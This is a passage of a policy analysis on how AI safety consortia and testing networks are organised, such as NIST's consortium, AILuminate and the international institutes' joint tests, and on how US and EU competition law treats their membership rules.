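Meta and the other five companies in the Frontier Model Forum were among the first members of the NIST consortium. Meta doesn't want rivals to write its safety standards, but joining posed little threat to any of the six, because NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products through the consortium and gives members no power over one another. A government agency can attract hundreds of organisations on these terms, but it is harder to tell how much they accomplish together.

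### How the NIST consortium grew

NIST first called for members in November 2023. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), each applicant had to write a letter describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST told applicants to leave out trade secrets because it wouldn't treat anything in the letters as proprietary.

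The consortium had received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). NIST's first membership list had a little over 220 names, and the consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024, so fewer than half of the letters led to membership in the first year. Some applicants may have lost interest or refused to sign the research agreement, so these figures don't show how many were rejected.

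The consortium's first members included Pfizer, several banks, the New York Public Library and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. They also included METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. A library probably can't test whether a model would help with a cyberattack, but it may know a lot about how ordinary people misunderstand a chatbot's answers. That knowledge would be relevant to one of the consortium's nine original tasks, which was to study how people make sense of AI in different settings.

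Under the research agreement, each member creates considerable administrative work for NIST. A new person on a member organisation's team can't take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them. If each of 280 members changed its team once a year, NIST would process more than one amendment every working day. This is a form of crowding, though it burdens NIST's staff more than the other members.

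The agreement also lets NIST change what members work on. In March 2025, NIST distributed a new version in which it told members' scientists to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

The entry criteria changed in the same direction. In 2023 an applicant could qualify through expertise in any of 17 fields, and by October 2026 there were 11. NIST had removed seven:

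- AI safety
- trustworthy AI
- responsible AI
- AI fairness
- red teaming
- teamwork between people and AI
- methods that study technology and society together

The new list added security vulnerabilities. A company that does red teaming could probably still qualify under that heading or under testing methods, but an organisation that works only on fairness would have more trouble. Since existing members could stay by signing an amendment, the new list mostly affects who joins next, and the consortium's membership may change slowly even though its purpose changed at once.

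### What the members produced

Members met in person for the first time in December 2024, ten months after the consortium's launch. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that they presented:

- findings on a template that organisations could use voluntarily to report how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ways to improve research into whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology
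- an assessment of how to protect models that companies offer as a service from deliberate misuse

All three could be useful, but NIST described findings and next steps, which are hard to judge from outside. A hundred companies adopting the template and publishing their reports, for example, would be stronger evidence.

In the 2023 call, NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". When NIST announced the new name in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST now promises a complete list of activities, goals and outcomes to members only.

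Members can't easily fill this gap, because NIST prescribes what they may say about the consortium and asks to review any opinion article before they publish it. These rules discourage companies from advertising their membership, but they also stop a university from telling the public that a task group has achieved nothing.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the consortium did little or did a lot in private. Even a good published standard wouldn't show that the consortium had helped, because NIST also takes public comments on many of its drafts, and a company could have sent the same advice without joining. To measure what membership adds, NIST could publish the drafts from before and after members' comments and mark the changes those comments led to.

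If the consortium did produce little, its size may not be the reason. A new administration took office six weeks after the December meeting, renamed the institute the consortium supported, and changed the members' research agreement. NIST had expected to take new applications in 2025 but didn't call for them until May 2026. It then expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" that August, which suggests they had at least slowed. A consortium of twenty organisations with the same host would have faced the same interruption.

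### Dividing hundreds of members into task groups

The renamed consortium does its work in six task groups. Three of them write draft standards, prepare documentation templates and look for gaps in the science of evaluation. NIST describes the other three as follows:

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Builds tools for NIST's programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI |
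| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations | Works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as false information, leaks and faulty reasoning |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Restarts an earlier group that shares methods for measuring what AI can do in these fields |

Task groups reduce the number of organisations that have to work together, but how much depends on how many groups each member joins. If 280 organisations were split equally among the six groups, each group would have about 47 members, or 1,081 pairs of members. The six groups together would have about 6,500 pairs, a sixth of the number in the undivided consortium. If every organisation joined three groups, each group would have 140 members on average, which would still be too many for most members to speak at a meeting.

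The groups also have to stay consistent with one another, and this coordination uses some of the time that smaller groups save in meetings. If the documentation group defines a "system" as a model with its safeguards and the evaluation group means the model alone, a company could fill in the template correctly and still describe the wrong thing. Someone has to check for such mismatches. The project behind the Global Partnership on AI's *Assuring AI in 2025* (2025), for example, had to liaise with all of that partnership's working groups in addition to doing its own research.

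A more promising advantage is that groups within one consortium can have different entry criteria. A software company could help write a documentation template without access to sensitive biology work. NIST has reserved the right to choose who takes part in separate national-security groups. PolicyRisk lists agriculture and energy among the consortium's areas of focus, so a seed company could be useful in one group and have no reason to attend the others.

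NIST's rule is to admit qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, as it was in 2023. It reviews new letters about twice a year (NIST, 2026). The order of arrival matters only if more organisations qualify than NIST has room for, and it hasn't announced a maximum.

Suppose 60 new organisations qualified for 40 places. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the first 40 might all be software companies, leaving the group on chemical and biological security without another biologist. Organisations with a lawyer or a grants office would also have an advantage, because they could complete the paperwork sooner. But the rule prevents existing members from keeping out a rival and leaves officials little room for favouritism. Reserving some places for scarce expertise would fix the shortage of biologists while keeping the rule for everyone else.

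### Large groups that published a benchmark

MLCommons, a member of NIST's consortium, is itself a large consortium of technology companies, universities and other research organisations. Researchers from outside its member companies take part in its working group on AI risk. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often AI systems give unsafe answers and that outsiders can inspect.

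The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and invasions of privacy. MLCommons keeps about half of the prompts secret, so that a developer can't simply train its model on the test. It gives each system one of five grades, mostly by comparing its unsafe answers with those of a reference system.

| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of all answers |
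| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

Suppose the reference gives 100 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts. A model that gives 60 would be "good", and one that gives 40 would be "very good". To be "excellent", a model would have to give fewer than 12. If MLCommons later chose a safer reference that gave only 50 unsafe answers, the model with 40 would drop to "good" without having changed.

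Many people can write prompts without agreeing on much, because each prompt adds to the total. But they have to agree on the limits between grades, since the same limits apply to every system. A developer whose model gives 160 unsafe answers would like the "good" grade to allow slightly more of them. If every person in the working group had a vote, that developer could send 20 employees to vote for the change. Giving each organisation one vote would prevent this, but a three-person start-up would then have as much say as Google. Admitting contributors freely is therefore much less risky than letting all of them vote on the grades.

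The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 member companies, has also published a set of tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia released the tests, called Model Risk Bench, on 1 December 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft developed the list of risks, and the article names six other contributors from the alliance. Most of the alliance's members probably didn't work on it, even if several more did than the article names.

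This isn't necessarily a failure. Anyone can download the tests from GitHub, so companies that contributed nothing can use them without burdening the contributors. But the size of the alliance is a poor guide to how many companies it takes to produce such a tool. Eight companies might have released much the same tool without the other members, although a larger alliance may help persuade developers to use it.

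Both benchmarks are also easier to finish than a standard that companies must follow. A developer that disagrees with AILuminate's grades can ignore them or publish results from another test, but it would probably argue much longer about the grade limits if a government refused to buy models graded below "good".

### The government testing network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair. According to NIST's 2024 fact sheet on the launch, the members had agreed on a mission statement before their first meeting. They had also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility.

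Ten governments could agree quickly on those qualities, such as reproducible assessments, because the qualities were uncontroversial and left the difficult decisions open. A rule requiring developers to delay any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would have been much more demanding, and the members would have had to agree on how to measure that help.

The network also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio or video. Three of its ten members promised money.

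| Source of money | Amount counted for the first year |
|---|---|
| United States | $3.8 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million |
| Australia | $1.42 million |
| Foundations and a fund backed by AI developers | $4.25 million |

South Korea promised the same amount for each of four years, so its full commitment was nearly twice the American one. The pattern resembles Olson's account of a few members paying for a good that everyone can use, but it only weakly supports his theory, because the other seven governments may have paid for similar research without announcing it there. The members' obligations were also light. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* was a reference for its supporters to consult when planning their own work.

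By December 2025 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and DSIT (2025), the British technology department, announced that the United Kingdom would coordinate it. The new name suits members that had dropped "safety" from their own names. The American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one had replaced "Safety" with "Security". Naming the network for measurement may help governments with different views on regulation stay in the same group, since they can agree on how often a model fails without agreeing on what to do about it.

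### Three exercises in joint testing

The network's main shared work has been three testing exercises. The institutes used all three partly to find out whether they could run the same evaluation and get comparable results.

| Date | Participants | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts and ability in several languages |
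| February 2025 | Nine members, not including the United States | Two open models | Five kinds of harm in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine members | Open and closed models | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks by AI agents |

Meta had released Llama 3.1 for anyone to download, so the institutes in the first exercise didn't need a company's permission or a confidentiality agreement. They still found that small differences in method could affect the results, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. For instance, a tester can store a model's numbers less precisely so the model fits on fewer chips. Two institutes could therefore report results for Llama 3.1 while running slightly different versions of it.

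A larger group was useful in the second exercise, which covered English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Three institutes would have struggled to find enough people to translate and check prompts in all ten languages. The participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts and used human reviewers and AI models to judge the answers. They found that safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that the AI judges varied in how reliable they were compared with people.

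Differences between judges can look like differences between languages. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers out of 100 in both French and Korean. If a strict judge finds all 20 in French and a lenient one finds only 12 in Korean, the model looks safer in Korean. The institutes could catch some of these errors by having both judges score the same sample first. They would still miss some, because an AI judge may understand French better than Korean.

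AI agents were even harder to compare, and participants in the third exercise focused more on how to test them than on which model did best. An agent may fail to complete a harmful task because it refuses or because it can't work out how. If testers look only at the result, an incompetent agent and a careful one both pass. To tell them apart, testers have to read what the agent did along the way, which takes much longer.

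The number of attempts allowed also affects the result. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent. An institute that allowed one attempt could call that agent fairly harmless while an institute that allowed ten called it dangerous, even if neither made an error.

Expanding from three leading institutes to nine participants added languages and staff, which fits the theory that members' efforts in joint testing mostly add up. But each new tester might also use a different method, so the network needed more documentation to keep the results comparable. The exercises don't show at what size the extra work would outweigh the benefit, because the network never ran the same test with both three and nine members.

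A founding member may also stop taking part in a network's exercises. The United States chaired the network and helped lead the first exercise, but didn't take part in the next two. The other members continued the exercises without it, which would have been harder if each one had needed unanimous consent or money from the chair.

### Proposals for observers and a secretariat

China was not a founding member of the network, although its developers make some of the best open models. Thurnherr (2025) set out proposals for the network, including a secretariat, associate or observer status for companies and Chinese bodies, and sharing different information with different members.

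Observer status could let non-members join some of the network's work without a vote. A Chinese research institute, for example, might help test a public model and see the prompts for that exercise, but not receive members' private findings or vote on the network's plans. The network's first meeting, in San Francisco, is a modest precedent. AI developers and scientists from governments outside the network attended, so members were already willing to discuss technical questions with outsiders.

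Without Chinese participation, the network can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, and it has already tested models in Mandarin. A Chinese institute could add knowledge of how people in China use the models and what safeguards local developers have tried. Its participation might also make Chinese developers more willing to accept a result, since they may dismiss even a well-designed test if they regard the network as a club of American allies.

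The objection to admitting observers is that they could learn sensitive information. A developer can use secret test prompts to train its model to pass, and a good test of whether a model can attack computers may outline an attack. Members might therefore talk less openly when observers were present. The network could avoid some of these problems by inviting observers only to exercises whose materials it planned to publish anyway, though those exercises would probably be the least important for national security.

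Companies could provide unreleased models, computing power and engineers, but their own products would be among those tested. A company that joined as an associate member could answer technical questions about its model and correct factual errors, but not vote on which results to publish. This would work only if the institutes could publish a bad result without losing the company's help in the next exercise. A company's promise of access for several years might protect the institutes better than inviting the company to each exercise separately.

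A secretariat would help mainly with coordination. Ten members form 45 pairs, and adding ten observers would raise that to 190, but a central office could keep all 20 informed through 20 links. Britain's coordinating role may already provide some of this, though a secretariat with its own staff would be less exposed to a change of government in one country. It would also cost money. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written before the first meeting, warned that collaboration takes staff time and capacity, and recommended clear goals, specific outputs and timelines. A member with four evaluators would have good reason to ask what it would gain before lending one to a secretariat.

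Sharing different information with different members is the most important of these proposals, because the others depend on it. For example, the network couldn't safely admit observers if everyone received everything. The network could publish test methods, give all members the results for public models, and show findings about unreleased models only to the institutes that tested them. Members who receive less may suspect that the rest are hiding something useful. They would have more reason to accept the limits if access depended on a published requirement, such as whether an institute can store secrets securely, that applied to allies as well as to China.

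### Wider arrangements in 2026

Three arrangements from 2026 involve AI companies but don't closely resemble a testing network. The first, which dates from July, is a US coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. The two sides need different things from each other. An electricity company can't repair a model, but it may be the first to notice an AI agent probing its systems. It needs a warning its engineers can act on, and usually doesn't need the jailbreak that made the attack possible. Such a group could therefore grow large without giving every member the most dangerous details.

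The White House accord has six signatories, and the Frontier Model Forum has six members. The signatories promised an internal team and an outside auditor for December, neither of which requires them to share anything with one another. If sixty companies signed, the first six would have almost no extra work, and one signatory's failure wouldn't stop the others from hiring their auditors.

We can therefore infer little from their small number about how many companies could take part. Nor can we infer that the promises are demanding, since a company that already had a safety team and an auditor could sign without doing anything new. The milestones are specific enough for outsiders to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is competent.

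The third arrangement is the Paris call of November 2026. Google and Meta, which develop some of the most widely used models, hadn't signed it when news of the call first appeared. They may have signed later, and a company may not sign because it objects to one sentence or because its lawyers need another week. Knowing what share of AI users the signatories serve and what each company has to change would be more useful than counting signatures.

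### Does a larger group ask less of its members?

Arrangements with the most members generally require less of each member, and NIST offers the closest comparison because it runs both large and small ones. In May 2026, the month it reopened the consortium, NIST announced testing agreements between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and three developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements let government evaluators test models before public release. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

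| Arrangement | Number taking part | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing agreements | One developer and one government centre in each | Access to models, including before release |
| White House accord | 6 companies | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Government testing network | 10 members, of which nine took part in each of the last two exercises | Staff time and tests under a common method |
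| NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organisations | Technical help and a signed research agreement |

NIST wanted broad advice on methods, so it invited hundreds of organisations to the consortium and asked little of each. Tests of unreleased models required secrecy, so it worked with one developer at a time. Sharing an unreleased model without safeguards with 280 organisations, including a public library, would not have been sensible. This doesn't necessarily mean that the consortium asked little of its members because it was large, since the kind of work could explain both.

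The accord weakens the pattern, since its six companies have to open their models only to an auditor. The comparison with other industries weakens it further. FINRA has thousands of members but can end a broker's business, because the law requires brokers to belong. A large AI body might also demand a lot from its members if developers couldn't sell their models without joining.

Comparing four arrangements with different hosts and purposes can't distinguish between these explanations. NIST could learn more by giving two of its task groups the same assignment, such as drafting a template for reporting dangerous capabilities. One group might have 10 members and the other 50, with a similar mix of companies and universities in each. Outside reviewers could compare the drafts without knowing which group wrote which, and NIST could record how long each draft took and how many members worked on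 it.

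## What competition law says about keeping firms out

Membership rules that suit a consortium's work can still break competition law. Rivals that set rules together can harm competition by colluding (for example, by agreeing to delay their products) or by excluding another rival from something it needs. Entry criteria mainly create a risk of exclusion, while group size affects the risks of both collusion and exclusion.

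The main American law is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and private companies can bring cases. A private company that wins normally collects three times its losses, so a developer that lost $10 million because a consortium shut it out could collect $30 million.

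### Market share and collusion

A group of three companies can attract more suspicion than a group of 300, because much depends on the members' combined market share. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that under former American guidelines, the DOJ and FTC presumed most collaborations lawful if the members together had 20% of the market or less. Research collaborations could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts could take their place. Twenty start-ups with 1% each would have met the 20% limit, but three developers with 25% each would not. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

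Market leaders are also more likely to have something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. If the six largest developers pool the attacks they have seen, a seventh can't build a similar collection by teaming up with two small firms. By contrast, an organisation that NIST turned away could usually still read the resulting standard.

Adding members makes exclusion less likely but can make collusion more effective. Suppose six of ten developers agree to delay their next models by three months. The other four can release theirs sooner and win customers, which gives the six a reason to break the agreement. If all ten belong to the consortium and agree to the delay, there is no developer outside the agreement to take their customers.

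Large groups also find it harder to collude. In Huck, Normann and Oechssler's market experiment, larger groups of firms competed harder. A secret agreement among 280 organisations probably wouldn't stay secret for long. The greater danger may be collusion in a committee of five leading firms inside a large, respectable consortium. Open membership does little to prevent that, so the consortium would also have to keep release dates, prices and customer plans out of the committee's meetings.

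### Three American cases on exclusion

The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of about 1,200 newspapers that shared their news. Its board could easily admit a newspaper that didn't compete with a member. But if a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a payment that could exceed $1 million for a new daily in New York. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies.

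After the ruling, the AP could still set entry conditions. But members could no longer control the admission of their direct competitors, and the AP's rules had to state that it would ignore an applicant's effect on competition with existing members. The ruling is an uncomfortable precedent for any AI consortium whose board consists of the applicant's rivals.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned access to a service, not membership. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that relied on private telephone lines to members of the exchange. The exchange temporarily approved the lines, then ordered its members to disconnect them. It gave Silver no warning and refused to tell him why.

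The exchange had a legal duty to police its members, which might have justified the order. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange because it had given Silver no notice, no reasons and no chance to reply. A body that has to explain its decisions will find it harder to disguise a commercial motive as a regulatory one.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limited that protection. Northwest, a cooperative that bought supplies for about 100 office-supply shops, expelled Pacific without a hearing or an explanation. Northwest later said that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, but Pacific believed it was expelled because it also sold wholesale to other shops.

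The Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal. To have it condemned without a full analysis, Pacific would have had to show at least that Northwest had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. Pacific could still buy from Northwest as a non-member, though it lost its share of the cooperative's profits. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to judge under the rule of reason.

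An AI consortium without a regulatory duty like the exchange's therefore may not owe a rejected applicant a hearing, but it would still be wise to offer one. If the applicant sues, the court will want to know why the consortium rejected it, and a reason recorded at the time is more convincing than one its lawyers supply later.

The cases suggest several conditions for a defensible membership criterion, though no court has issued a checklist for AI consortia. The criterion should serve the group's shared work, and an applicant's effect on members' sales is a poor reason to reject it. The consortium should write the criterion down before anyone applies, and existing members should meet it too. A rejected applicant should get reasons and be able to appeal to someone who doesn't compete with it. In a group that shares secrets, requiring a security audit could meet all these conditions. A minimum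 revenue of $1 billion would not serve the shared work, even if the group wrote it down and applied it to everyone.

### What the American statutes protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and members that notify the DOJ and FTC in time can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses instead of triple that amount. A rejected applicant can still sue, but if it won after losing $10 million, it would collect $10 million instead of $30 million.

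The act covers experiments, tests of models and exchanges of research information. It doesn't cover dividing up a market, most agreements that restrict how members sell their products, or exchanging price information that the research doesn't need. Felstead thinks jointly designing red-teaming tests would probably qualify, but an agreement to pause development may not. The protection also applies only to people making or carrying out a contract, so it might not cover informal cooperation between two laboratories.

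Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004, but only those whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Three companies that wrote a standard in private would have trouble qualifying, and so would SAFA if its founders kept control of who could take part. The protection covers only the standards body itself, so companies that used its meetings to fix prices couldn't rely on it.

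The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and provides an antitrust exemption for private companies that exchange signs of a cyber threat, or ways of defending against it, for cybersecurity purposes. A warning about hackers trying to steal a model would presumably qualify, but a finding that a model gives useful advice on growing a virus probably wouldn't, because it doesn't concern a threat to a computer system. The act also doesn't permit boycotts, so companies can't use it to justify an agreement to keep warnings from a rival.

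The act that provides this protection was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. The Senate had not begun floor debate on the bill by early November.

If the act lapses, sharing threat information won't automatically become illegal. The DOJ and FTC said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. As Mondaq points out, such a statement may persuade a court but governs only the agencies' conduct, so a private company could still sue.

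### Open participation in Europe

The equivalent European rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it applies to standards. An agreement on a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- all competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard
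- the procedure is transparent enough for outsiders to follow the work
- nobody has to comply with the standard
- anyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

Besides letting firms attend meetings, the body needs objective and non-discriminatory rules for allocating votes. A consortium that doesn't meet all four conditions isn't automatically breaking the law, but it loses this reassurance and has to consider the standard's likely effects on the market.

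The guidelines allow smaller groups. Limiting participation may be harmless if several standards compete, or if the group couldn't have adopted a standard with more participants. A group can also start small to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can get involved at the major milestones. Keeping outsiders informed and consulting them can reduce the harm from a closed process.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows that pattern fairly well, because outsiders could comment on it. A rule requiring customers to buy only from developers using the scale would be harder to defend, especially if outsiders couldn't vote on it.

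In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts applies Article 101 to AI safety and reaches a similar conclusion. Carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be allowed if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or expanding. Coordination that limits output or protects the leading firms is less likely to be allowed.

### Felstead's case for clearer rules

Felstead argues that most cooperation on safety would probably survive a legal challenge, but that fear of a challenge may stop developers from cooperating. A developer might decide that even a small chance of an investigation outweighs the benefit of testing a rival's model. He cites Anthropic's requests for clearer guidance but gives no example of a developer abandoning a project. The forum spent a year working with experts and lawyers on its sharing agreement, which suggests that legal caution at least slows cooperation.

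He examines four legal risks: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. Limits on output get the most attention because developers might agree to pause work when a model turns out to be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of such a pause in 2023.

| How the pause works | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
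| Developers sign a contract with one another to pause | Considerable, because a court might condemn it without weighing the benefits |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor, and one developer's failed test pauses the others too | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| A law requires the pause | None |

In the version with a shared auditor, a larger group would pause more often, and each pause could affect more of the market. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 47% with six developers and 96% with thirty. A consortium could reduce this problem by pausing only models that resemble the one that failed.

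Felstead proposes that Congress amend the research act to allow temporary, reviewable pauses in response to a specific danger. Felstead also proposes an exemption, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity act, for sharing information about frontier model risks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill, along with a provision that would let the DOJ and FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

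The agencies could act without Congress. They could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, or the DOJ could encourage developers to request a "business review", in which the DOJ says whether it intends to challenge a company's plan. The DOJ can decline to answer, and it can still sue after issuing a favourable letter.

Felstead examines four risks but leaves out exclusion, a significant gap for a consortium deciding whom to admit. The draft exemption would protect developers that exchange warnings, but it doesn't clearly protect those that agree to withhold them from a rival, so a consortium could get the exemption and still lose a case over its entry criteria.

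### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Lehane compared this work to aviation, where competitors have long cooperated on safety.

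These positions may conflict less than they seem to. Lehane was defending talks about safety, whereas Amodei also wanted rivals to slow development together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. OpenAI could therefore be right about sharing a jailbreak even if Anthropic is right that a joint slowdown needs permission.

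Officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said people should be suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because regulation could protect them from new competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were enough. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the DOJ's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

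The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, was more open to helping. He said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. None had asked for a meeting by 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption by 7 October.

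Critics outside government, including Cohere's Aidan Gomez, shared Ferguson's suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Cohere has a commercial interest because it competes with the companies it criticised, but that doesn't make its concern wrong. The AP's rules show that established firms can use membership to keep competitors out.

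Antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doesn't name them or give the number of replies, so this is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. But one respondent raised an important objection based on a 1978 case, in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members shouldn't compete on price because cheap work could be dangerous. On that reasoning, AI companies can't justify suppressing competition just by saying that competition is unsafe.

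According to Kitson, a bill by US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. This is narrower than permission for firms to agree to slow AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation.

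European officials gave the companies little encouragement. The EU's antitrust chief argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). A Commission spokesman knew of no approach from Anthropic about slowing development and said the Commission wouldn't hold such bilateral talks anyway (Politis, *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*).

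The DOJ's AI guidance of 3 December 2026 is a memo about companies' internal controls and criminal misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It does not cover consortium membership, so a consortium that wants to know whether it can reject an applicant still has to work mainly from the older cases.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose a consortium of six leading developers shares unpublished jailbreaks. A seventh developer, which publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), applies to join. The consortium rejects the application because the developer has no published safety framework. The developer writes one and applies again, and the consortium rejects it for publishing its weights.

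| | No safety framework | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to sharing jailbreaks | Shows how the applicant handles risks | Doesn't show whether the applicant can keep a secret |
| What the applicant must do | Write and follow a framework | Give up its way of doing business |
| Do existing members comply? | Yes, if all six have published one | No, if any of them also releases open models |
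| Benefit to members' sales | Probably small | Possibly large, because free models compete with paid ones |

Rejecting an applicant because it has no safety framework is much easier to defend. The FMF already has a similar condition, and an applicant can meet it without becoming less of a competitor. The consortium should still say in advance what a framework must contain. If it accepted a two-page document from a founder but demanded fifty pages from a newcomer, the criterion would look like an excuse to keep the newcomer out.

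Rejecting the developer because it publishes its weights is riskier. The safety concern is real, since nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it doesn't explain why the developer shouldn't hear about a jailbreak when a warning could help it fix the next version. The 1978 case also makes it risky for the members to argue that customers are safer without a free alternative to the members' own products.

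A group like the FMF would also find it hard to explain rejecting an outside developer for releasing an open model, because one of its own members, Meta, has released one. The timing would look bad too. Like Pacific, the developer could argue that the stated reason wasn't the real one, and an email complaining about the developer's low prices would help prove it.

The developer might still lose if it could get similar warnings elsewhere and customers didn't care about membership, because the consortium might then lack the market power that mattered in *Northwest*. The developer's case would be stronger if banks and governments bought only from members.

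The consortium could also address the risk with narrower requirements. If it feared outsiders might extract secret jailbreaks from a downloadable model, it could bar all members from training downloadable models on shared material. The developer could then join and keep publishing its other models. If the consortium doubted the developer could keep secrets, it could require the developer to pass the same security audit that all six existing members had passed.
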